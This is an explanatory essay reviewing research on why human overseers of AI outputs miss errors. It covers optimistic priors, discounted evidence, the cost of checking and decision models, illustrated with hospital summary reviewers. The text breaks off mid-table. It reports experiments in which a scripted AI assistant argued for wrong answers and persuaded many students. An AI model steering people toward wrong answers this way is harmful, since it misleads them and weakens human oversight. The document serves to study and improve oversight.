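An easier version of the test is to record the person's answer before the AI gives its own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability before discussing some of them with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the last discussion was about the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant argued for the wrong answer and persuaded 42% of the students who talked with it. These students had known the right answer, or at least had firmly held it, so a simple lack of knowledge cannot explain why they gave it up.

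### Finding out that the AI was wrong

Even a skilled and attentive overseer will miss some errors, and can learn from those only if somebody reports them. Jones and colleagues tested how much such feedback matters in the same experiment. Before the last question, the assistant had argued for the right answer all four times with some students and for the wrong answer all four times with others. In half of the conditions, students saw the correct answer after each discussion.

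With feedback, the assistant persuaded 67% of students on the last question if its earlier answers had all been right and 21% if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much these students relied on the assistant, because nobody had told them the answers were wrong.

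An investigator who had only the assistant's record and the students' choices might conclude that the students without feedback were ignoring its failures. The investigator also needs a record of what each person found out, and when. In the hospital, family doctors may well report wrong doses, but if their reports go to a complaints office that never contacts the reviewers, any assessment of how Maria or Tom updates should exclude those reports.

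### Changing one's mind without changing one's behavior

In an earlier experiment without feedback, students picked up something about the assistant's reliability. On a seven-point scale of how often it was incorrect, they gave an average of 4.0 to the assistant that had been wrong in the first four discussions and 3.0 to the one that had been right. Yet on the last question, they followed the previously wrong assistant 89% of the time and the previously right one 90%. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been aware of the problem, but too faintly to affect what they did, or that they may have based their ratings on how often they had ended up agreeing with the assistant.

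*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports a similar gap. In that 2026 experiment, information about an AI shifted some of people's beliefs about its accuracy in the expected direction but did not meaningfully change how they used its recommendations overall.

An overseer may estimate the AI's accuracy correctly and still accept nearly everything it produces, possibly because checking takes too much time or effort. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from what she signs off on would conclude that she had not updated. So an investigator has to ask overseers how accurate they think the AI is and record separately how often they accept its output.

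### When skipping the check is rational

Huang and colleagues work out what a rational worker with accurate beliefs would do if checking takes effort. In a simplified version of their model with only one kind of check, the net benefit to the worker of checking an output is

(1 − p) × d × (gv − k) − e

Here p is the worker's estimate of the AI's accuracy, and d is the chance that a check catches an error. If a check catches an error, the worker redoes the task at a cost of k and gets it right with probability g. A correct result is worth v more to the worker than a wrong one, and checking costs e.

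Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that the AI gets 95% of summaries right. A check takes her 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Rewriting a faulty summary takes 10 minutes, and she gets it right 90% of the time. She values a correct summary at an hour of effort. The expected gain from a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 60 − 10), or about 1.8 minutes, which is less than the 4 minutes it takes. She therefore skips the check and misses one error in every 20 summaries, even though she shows neither prior optimism nor biased updating.

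The hospital has more to lose from a wrong dose than the reviewer does. If it values a correct summary at ten hours, the same check is worth about 21 minutes, so the hospital would want her to do it. But she will check only if she believes the AI's accuracy is below about 88.6%. Because of this threshold, a better AI can lead to worse results. With an AI that is right 88% of the time, she checks, and about 97% of the final summaries are correct. If an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy to 89%, she stops checking, and only 89% are correct. Huang and colleagues find the same kind of abrupt switch in their full model.

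The argument is theoretical, but some people do seem to reason this way. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem to deserve as much effort.

Making checks quicker can help distinguish a reviewer who skips them rationally from an optimist. If the software displayed the relevant line of the letter beside each dose, so that a check took one minute, the reviewer in the example would start checking, because the expected benefit of 1.8 minutes would exceed the time spent. Someone who believed the AI was right 99% of the time would expect a benefit of only 0.4 minutes and would still skip the check. Huang and colleagues also consider paying workers for checks that the institution can observe, and in the model this makes more workers check. In practice, a hospital that rewards visible checking may get more of the general checks that failed 23 times in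 the coding study.

### How an optimistic prior can protect itself

The time needed for checking becomes a bigger problem when the overseer's prior is also wrong. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, but Maria believes it is right 95% of the time, with a prior strength of 20. If she knew the true figure, she would expect a 4-minute check to save her 5.3 minutes, and she would do it. Because she expects it to save only 1.8 minutes, she skips it. She therefore finds no errors, and unless someone else reports one, she still believes the AI is right 95% of the time the next day and skips the checks again. Her unchanged belief is consistent with Bayes' rule, because she has no new evidence.

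If the hospital required full checks and told her about any errors she missed, her belief would fall below 88.6% after about 35 summaries, and from then on she would choose to check. If nobody told her about the missed errors and she counted those summaries as correct, the same drop would take about 200 summaries.

A reviewer who underrates the AI, by contrast, checks everything, sees how good the work is and raises her estimate, at least until she no longer thinks checking is worthwhile. Optional checking therefore tends to correct pessimism but not optimism.

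The result can differ when people learn about the machine in other ways. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision maker who finds out whether a machine was right only if they decide to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. Under some conditions, this person never settles on whether the machine is better than they are, and may also come to believe wrongly that it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws on this work to argue that repeated use alone cannot fully solve the problem, because selective feedback is built into many ways people work with AI.

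In Trattner's theory, as in Maria's case, people check the AI less as they come to see it as more reliable. But the theory assumes that they receive a correct explanation after every case, whether or not they checked, so their beliefs can still move toward the truth. A hospital could come closer to this by having a second person check a random sample of summaries and report each result to the reviewer who signed that summary.

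An occasional visible failure may not be enough to keep overseers checking. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Peers may also discourage checking. In the model from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people who see their peers use AI output unchecked find it more attractive to do the same.

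### Ruling out the other causes

An investigator can work through these causes in the following order, using a seeded error or one whose details are already known.

1. Find out whether the overseer inspected the part of the source that would have revealed the error. If not, make the check quicker or compulsory and see whether the error still gets through.
2. If the overseer did look there, have them judge similar items without the AI's answer. If they fail, the problem is at least partly one of skill.
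3. List the errors that the overseer caught or heard about. If there are hardly any, nobody can yet judge how this person updates, and a high opinion of the AI may simply be an untested prior.
4. Ask how accurate the overseer thinks the AI is, and compare the answer with its true accuracy on the task. If the estimate is about right, look for the cause in workload, incentives or the overseer's confidence in their own judgment.
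5. If the estimate is too high even though the overseer has seen and recognized a fair number of errors, investigate whether it started too high, whether the errors moved it too little, or both.

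## Telling the two apart within a single judgement

An overseer may form too high an opinion of an AI over months, but she misses each error in a single judgement. When the AI proposes a dose that looks odd, she has to combine her existing sense of how often it makes mistakes with how odd this dose looks. If she approves the dose anyway, she may have expected too few mistakes, or she may have given the dose's oddness too little weight.

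### Two ways to dismiss a warning

Suppose a quarter of the AI's summaries are wrong, and the hospital adds an automatic check that compares each summary with the letter. The check flags 80% of the wrong summaries, but also 10% of the right ones. Maria, who believes her manager, expects only 5% of summaries to be wrong.

Out of 1,000 summaries, Maria would expect 50 to be wrong and 950 to be right. The check would flag 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones, so the probability that a flagged summary is wrong would be 40/135, or 0.30. Someone who correctly expected 250 wrong summaries would expect 200 justified flags and 75 false ones, for a probability of 0.73. Maria can therefore follow Bayes' rule exactly and still conclude that a flagged summary is probably fine.

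Now suppose Tom, in his first week, correctly expects 25% of summaries to be wrong, but also puts the probability for a flagged one at 0.30. His prior cannot explain this. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The check flags wrong summaries 8 times as often as right ones (0.80/0.10), so the likelihood ratio is 8 and Tom's odds should go from 1:3 to 8:3. He ended up at 0.30, which means he multiplied his odds by only about 1.3, as if the check flagged right summaries nearly as often as wrong ones.

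Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the starting belief and the weight of the evidence become two separate numbers.

| Reviewer | Log odds before the flag | Added by the flag | Log odds after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | −2.94 | 2.08 | −0.86 |
| Tom | −1.10 | 0.25 | −0.85 |
| A fair reviewer | −1.10 | 2.08 | 0.98 |

As with overseers A and B, a supervisor can tell Maria and Tom apart by asking for their estimates both before and after the flag. She also needs to ask how accurate they think the check is, because Tom might sincerely believe that it flags 62% of correct summaries, which would justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

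His reaction to summaries that the check does not flag can settle this. If he thinks the check is that poor, a clean result should lower his estimate only from 25% to 15%. If he lowers it to 7%, which would be right only for a good check, he is trusting the check when the result favors the AI and discounting it when it doesn't.

A second warning also shows the difference between the two reviewers. If another independent check with the same error rates flags the summary, Maria's estimate rises to 0.77, but Tom's rises to only about 0.35, assuming he discounts the new flag as heavily as the old one.

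### The threshold for calling something an error

Supervisors usually see whether a reviewer questioned a summary, but seldom learn how likely she thought it was to be wrong. Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyze such yes-or-no decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this theory, each output seems more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones, so she has to choose a threshold of suspicion above which she calls an output wrong.

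Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she can distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures where she puts the threshold. Both come from her hit rate H, the share of wrong outputs she questions, and her false-alarm rate F, the share of right outputs she questions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose one reviewer questions 80% of wrong summaries and 20% of right ones, and another questions 60% and 8%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, but the second has a higher threshold, 0.58 instead of 0. A third reviewer, who questions 60% of wrong summaries and 20% of right ones, has a sensitivity of only 1.1, so she is worse at recognizing errors.

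This comparison has to include false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that counts only hits rewards people for being suspicious of everything. If a test contains few errors, a reviewer may also catch all of them, which would make her sensitivity infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so catching five out of five counts as 5.5/6, or 92%.

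The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. If q is the share of outputs that the overseer expects to be wrong, she should question an output when its likelihood ratio is above

((1 − q)/q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

If both mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 19 for Maria and 3 for someone who expects 25% of summaries to be wrong. The flag's likelihood ratio of 8 lies between them. But if a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless second look, the thresholds fall to 1.9 and 0.3, and even Maria should open the letter again. Her optimism justifies signing only if a missed error is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless second look, which is hard to believe when the error is a wrong dose.

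A reviewer may have a high threshold for acting on a suspicious summary because she expects few errors, because she cares more about wasted time than about missed errors, or because she discounts every suspicious sign. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists prior beliefs, judgmental biases and the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the influences on how overseers interpret what they notice, and all of these can move the threshold.

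An experiment on perception shows that the threshold reveals little about its cause. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether lines were longer or shorter than a reference line. They biased the answers in three ways: by adding arrowheads that create an illusion of length, by making one answer correct more often, and by penalizing one kind of mistake more heavily. On some trials, instead of judging, participants reproduced the length of the line they had just seen. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations.

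| Source of bias | Effect on the threshold | Effect on the reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| One answer more common | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| One mistake more costly | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three shifted the threshold, but only the illusion changed what people saw. The researchers needed a second kind of response to discover this. A hospital could collect a similar second response by having reviewers enter the dose from the letter. This would show whether someone who accepted a wrong dose had misread the letter or had read it correctly and signed anyway.

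A shifted threshold may also be correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person aided by a warning system should use a lower threshold when the system has given an alert and a higher one when it has not. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept an AI's advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm it when the person is more accurate. An investigator needs to know the AI's true error rate and the consequences of wrong decisions to show that a reviewer's threshold is too high, and cannot tell from the threshold alone why it is too high.

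### Fast and slow decisions

Response times can provide some of the missing information. The drift diffusion model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total begins between two boundaries, here "accept" and "question", and the person decides when it reaches one of them. The starting point represents a lean toward one answer before any evidence arrives. The drift rate is how fast, and in which direction, the evidence moves the total on average. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, because wider boundaries require more evidence for a decision. The non-decision time is the time spent on things like taking in the display and pressing a key.

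The model resembles the table of log odds, with the evidence arriving bit by bit. Maria starts close to "accept" because of her prior. Tom starts in a reasonable place, but when a summary is wrong, his total moves toward "question" too slowly, or even toward "accept", because he discounts the signs of an error.

These two faults should affect fast and slow decisions differently. If the total starts close to "accept", a little noise can push it over the boundary at once, so many of the fastest decisions will be acceptances. The starting point has little influence on slow decisions, because the total has usually wandered far from it by then. A biased drift rate pushes the total in one direction for as long as the decision lasts. Maria should therefore miss errors mostly in her quickest decisions, while Tom should also miss them in his slower ones.

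Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, clearly demonstrated the effect of a prior. Seven people judged which way a briefly shown pattern was tilted, and the researchers varied how often each tilt occurred. When one tilt made up 75% of trials instead of 25%, people became more likely to report it, whichever tilt they had seen. The increase averaged about 30 percentage points in the faster half of their responses and disappeared in the slower half. An online repetition with 50 people gave the same pattern.

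Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found a similar difference when they ran the line experiment with immediate responses. When one answer was more common, or one mistake was penalized more, the bias was strongest in the fastest responses and shrank in slower ones, while the bias from the illusion stayed about the same. Penalties therefore affected responses in much the same way as expectations, so a shifted starting point doesn't prove that someone has an optimistic prior.

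A biased drift rate can reflect a deliberate and sensible strategy, so it does not prove that someone weighs evidence badly. Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, asked 16 people to look for a square in a stream of flickering textures. In some blocks they told participants to report as many squares as possible and penalized misses. In others they told them to report only squares they were certain of and penalized false alarms. Participants shifted their thresholds to suit the instructions and penalties. For 15 of the 16, a model in which the drift rate changed fit better than one in which the starting point changed.

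Expectations can affect the drift rate as well as the starting point. In research described in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, pathologists and novices judged images of cells, and a cue that one type was more likely moved their starting points slightly toward that answer. But *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* reports an analysis in which the best model had prior information changing both the starting point and the drift rate. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in traffic research, also warns that estimates of these quantities can trade off against one another.

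A reviewer may also be more or less cautious without leaning either way. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed 46 people X-rays of limbs with advice on whether a bone was broken, and said the advice came from either an AI or other participants. People agreed with the two sources about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was said to come from the AI. Using a close relative of the drift diffusion model, the researchers attributed the delay to a higher decision threshold for AI advice and found no difference in how fast evidence accumulated. A second experiment, in which the human advice was said to come from expert radiologists, gave the same result. An overseer in a hurry might instead lower her threshold for both accepting and questioning work, and so miss more errors and question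 more good work.

Each participant in the first X-ray experiment made 392 decisions, most of them within a few seconds. This design suits an overseer who approves one brief item after another, but not a programmer who spends ten minutes testing a function, because that time includes many smaller decisions about what to read and try.

### An application to trust in AI

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) used the drift diffusion model to study why people prefer an AI for some questions and a person for others. They gave 102 Colombian university students 30 hypothetical situations in which they might want guidance, some calling for facts and others concerning relationships. The students moved a slider between an AI and a human adviser, and the researchers recorded each choice and how long it took.

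The average drift rate was −1.26 (toward the AI) in the factual situations and 0.70 (toward the human) in the social ones. The starting point was 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the preferences come mainly from how people accumulate evidence, with little initial bias, and recommend that efforts to correct trust in AI focus on how people process evidence.

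This conclusion goes further than the design allows. In the model, the drift rate and the distance between the boundaries can differ between situations, but the starting point cannot. If students leaned toward the AI on factual questions and toward people on social ones before weighing anything, this could appear in the model only as a difference in drift rate or boundary distance. The single starting point for all 30 situations could then look neutral because the two leanings canceled out.

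The students also never saw the AI answer anything. The "evidence" they accumulated must have come from what they already thought about AI and human advisers, which for an overseer would be part of the prior. The experiment tells us something about how decisively people apply these opinions, but it doesn't test how they respond to signs that an AI has made an error.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes the opposite diagnosis, that a smoothly presented AI suggestion pushes the starting point toward acceptance, so that people need hardly any evidence to agree. It recommends fitting a drift diffusion model to test this. The model would have to let both the starting point and the drift rate vary with the suggestion, and some trials would have to include wrong suggestions.

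### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the overseer's situation. It studies scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, discussed the question with an AI model and then gave new probabilities. The researchers told them that the AI was correct most of the time. When asked directly beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

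Participants' log odds moved toward the AI's original answer by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Participants ended up 71% accurate, below the AI's 75%. Reading arguments for both answers before the discussion reduced the average move from 1.60 to 1.07 and improved accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong, but not overall.

An ordinary prior could explain most of this. Someone who thinks an AI is right 79% of the time should move by 1.33 on hearing its answer, which matches the average move across all questions. The AI was actually right 75% of the time, which would justify a move of 1.10. On average, then, the participants behaved much like people who update without bias but start out slightly too optimistic about the AI. The smaller move toward wrong answers is hard to interpret, because the AI sometimes argued for the right answer during the discussion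 even though its original answer was wrong.

The second study reveals more because it measured belief three times. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability before seeing the AI's written answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to look up. The AI's answers were again right 75% of the time.

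Participants were even more confident in the AI's answer after their research than after reading it, including when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The list of points did not improve accuracy, which was 73% among participants who received it and 74% among the others.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have raised their confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. In one Lojban question, for instance, the AI explained that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both possible translations began with those words, so confirming their meaning could not help anyone choose between them. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that a summary gives the right name, ward and date might then feel surer about the dose.

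An optimistic prior alone would not explain the increase. Participants had already been able to take the AI's reputation into account when they gave their second probability. In log odds, a prior changes where a fair learner starts, but not how far or in which direction a given piece of evidence moves her. If she also understands how search results tend to differ between right and wrong answers, her research should, on average, make her less confident in the wrong ones.

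The result suggests that something went wrong after the prior had had its effect, but it doesn't establish that people discounted contrary evidence. They may never have found any, either because the questions were hard or because they searched mainly for what the AI had told them. Some may also have been slow to accept the AI's answer and finished doing so during the research. The main analysis measures how far beliefs moved but does not score the evidence each participant found.

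There is some indication that good evidence was available. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, although two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small for firm conclusions and was not randomly assigned. But participants had recorded their screens during their research, so experts who did not know the AI's answers could rate how strongly the pages each person read favored one answer. Comparing those ratings with each person's change in belief would test how people weighed what they found.

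### When the AI agrees or disagrees

A study of self-diagnosis appears to show biased weighing more directly. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) gave 81 people eight short descriptions of symptoms each. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then heard a recorded recommendation that they believed came from an AI. By design, it agreed with them half of the time, whatever they had chosen. They then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

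When the AI agreed with participants, their average confidence rose by 0.96 points. When it disagreed, their confidence fell by only 0.09 points, although they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of these cases, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this difference as a sign of confirmation bias, because they would expect disagreement to lower confidence about as much as agreement raises it in someone equally sensitive to both.

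A fair learner would not necessarily do that. Suppose two people both think the AI is right 70% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the other two diagnoses. One is 50% sure of her first choice, the other is 80% sure, and each considers the remaining two diagnoses equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the following confidence in the diagnosis each finally chooses.

| Confidence in first choice | After the AI agrees | After the AI disagrees |
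|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 61%, in the AI's diagnosis |
| 80% | 95% | 59%, in her own diagnosis |

On average, agreement raises their confidence by 24 percentage points, while disagreement lowers it by only 5, even though neither of them is biased. The drop after disagreement is small because the person who switches becomes a little more confident than she was before, while the one who keeps her diagnosis becomes less confident, and the two changes nearly cancel out. The participants showed the same pattern, with those who switched gaining 0.24 points and those who kept their diagnosis losing 0.36.

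The researchers also compared only the cases in which people kept their first diagnosis, and the difference between agreement and disagreement remained, which is harder to explain without bias. But the people who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed probably include those who think little of the AI and so should barely react to it. Since the researchers did not measure how accurate participants expected the AI to be, priors could still explain the difference. By asking participants for that estimate and for a probability for each of the three diagnoses, they could calculate how much each person should have updated.

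Even if the bias is real, it differs from Tom's, because a person who favors her own diagnosis protects her own opinion, while Tom protects the AI's reputation. The difference matters most when the overseer is right and the AI is wrong. If she has read the letter and decided that the dose is 5 milligrams, attachment to her own view will help her reject a summary that gives 50, whereas someone with Tom's bias would defer to the AI. In the self-diagnosis study, people abandoned their own choice in nearly half the cases where the AI disagreed, which does not suggest that they were strongly attached to it.

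If the overseer and the AI make the same mistake, her bias toward her own opinion and her bias toward the AI both lead her to accept it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe research by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumor. When an AI repeated a pathologist's faulty estimate, it reinforced the error. The two biases are also hard to separate when people see the AI's answer first, as in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, because they may adopt that answer as their own before they look for evidence. To separate them, an investigator could record the reviewer's own reading first, then flag some summaries that agree with it and some that do not. A reviewer who protects her own opinion would discount flags mainly on summaries that agree with her reading, while one who protects the AI would also discount flags on summaries that contradict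 it.

### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

The faults suspected so far involve holding on to an earlier belief. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that overseers may instead forget what they knew beforehand. They describe over-reliance as a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case.

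Suppose an AI reads patients' records and warns of a drug allergy. It detects 90% of allergies but also gives a warning for 10% of patients who have none. If 5% of patients have the allergy, the probability that a warning is correct is only 0.32. Someone who ignores the 5% and starts by treating allergy and no allergy as equally likely will put it at 0.90. People may also reach 0.90 by confusing the chance of a warning when there is an allergy with the chance of an allergy when there is a warning.

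This person neglects a prior about the patient, whereas prior optimism is about the AI. She may know the AI's error rates exactly and still accept too many of its warnings. One way to identify her would be to compare wards where the allergy is rare with wards where it is common. If she neglects base rates, she will accept warnings equally often on both. An overseer who overrates the AI but otherwise reasons without bias would accept fewer warnings where the allergy is rare.

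Base-rate neglect can make people accept an AI's output too readily, but it can also make them trust the AI less by accepting a warning about it too quickly. If Maria ignored her belief that only 5% of summaries are wrong, she would put the probability that the flagged summary was wrong at 0.89 and open the letter again. Mikhaylova and colleagues' account is a theoretical proposal, and they have not yet tested whether base-rate neglect explains the errors that overseers miss.

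They also draw on older research on the bias, which found that when evidence is unreliable, people tend to become less confident in their prediction without moving it toward the base rate. Asking a reviewer how confident she is may therefore reveal little about how she combined her prior knowledge with the evidence. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface in which users first state how probable they think an outcome is, then see the AI's suggestion and its error rates, and finally see the probability that follows from Bayes' rule. If users also entered a revised estimate before seeing that probability, the interface would record both their initial estimate and how much they changed it.

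## Measuring beliefs before and after each outcome

An overseer's estimates before and after a warning show how she handled a single summary. To find out how she learns about the AI itself, a supervisor has to ask her how often she expects it to be right, and keep asking as the results come in. Biswas and colleagues did this in their experiment on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. A hospital could adapt their questions as follows.

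1. Before the overseer has seen any of the AI's work, ask how likely she thinks it is, from 0 to 100, that the next summary will be correct.
2. Ask her to imagine that this summary turns out to be correct, and to say how likely she would then think it is that the following one will be correct.
3. Ask her the same about a summary that turns out to be wrong.
4. Each time she learns whether a real summary was correct, ask the first question again.

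Her first answer is the mean of her prior. Her next two are about outcomes that have not happened yet, and the supervisor can use them to work out how strong the prior is. Her answers to the repeated question then record how she updates.

### Working out the strength of a prior

Suppose an overseer answers 80, 82 and 73. Under the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark, a prior with mean m and strength n becomes (nm + 1)/(n + 1) after one success and nm/(n + 1) after one failure. The gap between the two is

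1/(n + 1)

whatever the mean. Her gap is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, so n + 1 is about 11 and her prior has a strength of about 10.

The method works better for weak priors than for firm ones. If people answer in whole numbers, a stated gap of 9 points could be anything from 8 to 10, which puts the strength between 9 and 11.5. A stated gap of 2 points could be anything from 1 to 3, which puts the strength between 32 and 99. A supervisor who suspects a firm prior could ask about ten outcomes at once. For a prior of strength n, the gap between ten successes and ten failures is 10/(n + 10), which is 17 points for a strength of 49 and 9 points for a strength of 99. But ten failures in a row would make many people suspect that the system had broken down, and they would no longer be answering the question the supervisor meant to ask.

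### Spotting a discount before any error has happened

The overseer gives three answers, but her prior has only two unknowns, its mean and its strength, so the extra answer can be used to check whether she intends to treat successes and failures alike. Someone who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time should find a failure four times as surprising as a success, so a failure should lower her estimate by about four times as much as a success raises it. The answers 80, 82 and 73 come close to this, with a rise of 2 points after a success and a fall of 7 after a failure.

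Suppose another overseer's estimate is 80, and he says it would rise to 82 after a success and fall to 78 after a failure. The 2-point rise implies a strength of 9, so a failure should lower his estimate by 8 points, to 72. To end up at 78, he would have to count a failure as less than a quarter of an observation while counting a success in full. Rounding to whole numbers cannot explain this. Even with the most favorable rounding, the rise would be 1 point and the fall 3, when the fall should be at least 4.

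A researcher who looked only at the gap would miss the discount, because the overseer's 4-point gap would suggest a prior with a strength of 24 and no bias. The quality checks that Biswas and colleagues name would also miss it, because they detect answers that are out of range, in the wrong order or degenerate, and the overseer's answers are none of these.

### Hypothetical errors and real ones

People may respond differently to a real error than to an imagined one. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) tested this in *Contingent Belief Updating* with two bags that held known mixtures of blue and orange balls. A computer picked one bag at random and drew a ball from it, and participants estimated how likely it was that the ball had come from each bag. One group saw the ball's color before estimating. A second group gave the estimate they would make if the ball were one particular color, and a third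 did this for both colors on the same screen.

Participants who imagined a single color gave answers more than 50% further from the correct one than those who saw a real ball. They also tended to adjust their estimates too little, and their answers were noisier. When participants answered for both colors together, the error was about a third larger than with a real ball. Comparing the two colors eliminated the disadvantage when both were equally informative, but didn't help when one was more informative than the other. Aina and colleagues trace the remaining error to people who treated the two colors as equally informative when they were not.

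An overseer may estimate an AI's accuracy at 80% and predict that he would revise this to 82% after a success or 78% after a failure. He is treating the two outcomes as equally informative, although at an expected accuracy of 80% a failure should move his estimate much more. He may have answered this way because the question is difficult, not because he intends to excuse errors. The supervisor can check by asking for his estimate again after he learns of the AI's first real error. If it has fallen to about 72%, the question produced the apparent discount, but if it has fallen only to 78%, he does discount failures.

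The opposite pattern is more revealing. Tom might have answered 75, 76 and 71 in the spring, as a fair learner with a prior strength of 20 would, but then left his estimate at 75 after each error he caught. Unless he had a sound reason to excuse each error, he would have failed to meet his own standard.

These questions can't always distinguish a conservative learner from a firm believer, because a conservative learner who knows her own habits can give the same three answers. Comparing her answers with her later reports shows whether she updates as much as she said she would, but not whether that was the right amount. A drawing of her whole belief, like the histograms that Howe and colleagues used, is therefore still useful.

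### One AI, three levels of accuracy

Biswas and colleagues scripted their AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. The 240 participants completed 7,200 trials, and on each one they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and the position of the errors within each task. A person who expected 70% accuracy in every task would have been too optimistic by 40 points about grammar and too pessimistic by 20 about images.

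Participants with a greater propensity to trust automation started with higher expectations. Each additional point on the five-point propensity scale was associated with a prior 8.43 percentage points higher, or 7.29 points higher after the researchers adjusted for AI literacy and enjoyment of effortful thinking. AI literacy was separately associated with higher priors, by 2.27 points per scale point, although a higher prior is not necessarily too high.

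Beliefs also seemed to carry over from one task to the next. Participants who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than others began the next task about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Some of this may be because certain people think highly of any AI. When the researchers compared each participant only with himself or herself, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Such comparisons tend to understate the carry-over when each person contributes only two data points, so this result isn't decisive.

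The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Each additional point of AI accuracy in the previous task raised a participant's prior for the next task by about 0.09 points. A participant who had just seen the AI get 90% of answers right would start the next task with a prior about 5 points higher than one who had just seen it get 30% right. The effect is modest, but a hospital that moves a reviewer from discharge summaries to another kind of document should ask the first three questions again, because her prior for the new task may reflect her experience with the old one.

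In an analysis that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, a 40-point higher belief in the AI was associated with roughly double the odds of letting it answer, while 40-point higher self-confidence was associated with roughly half the odds. The link between belief and reliance was weakest in the image task, where people already let the AI answer most often. These are associations, and letting an AI answer is a cruder decision than checking an output for errors, but they suggest that the ratings people report are related to how they act.

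### How the updating slope works

To measure updating, Biswas and colleagues first calculated how far a fair learner with each participant's prior would have moved after each outcome. This step is

(outcome − fair learner's current belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, n is the prior strength worked out from the hypothetical answers, and t is the number of outcomes so far. They then took each participant's reported changes within a task and subtracted that person's average change. After doing the same with the fair learner's steps, they fitted a straight line to the pairs. A slope of 1 would mean that people moved as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and a slope below 1 that they moved less.

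The slope was 0.52, estimated from 3,430 reported changes from participants whose hypothetical answers passed the strictest checks. Looser rules that admitted up to 6,560 changes gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49, so the result depends little on which participants the researchers included.

Since n came from the participants' own answers, the slope compares how much they updated with how much those answers implied they would. The weaknesses that Aina and colleagues found in hypothetical answers could distort the slope in either direction. If participants understated how much an imagined outcome would move them, their priors would look too firm and the fair steps would be too small, which would make the slope too high. Noise in the answers would make it too low. The figure of one half is therefore approximate.

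A single slope combines successes and failures, which is a more serious limitation for anyone worried about missed errors. Suppose three overseers each expect the AI to be right 80% of the time and then see four successes and one failure. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a fair learner would move up 2 points after each success and down 8 after the failure.

| Overseer | After each success | After the failure | Total change | Slope |
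|---|---|---|---|---|
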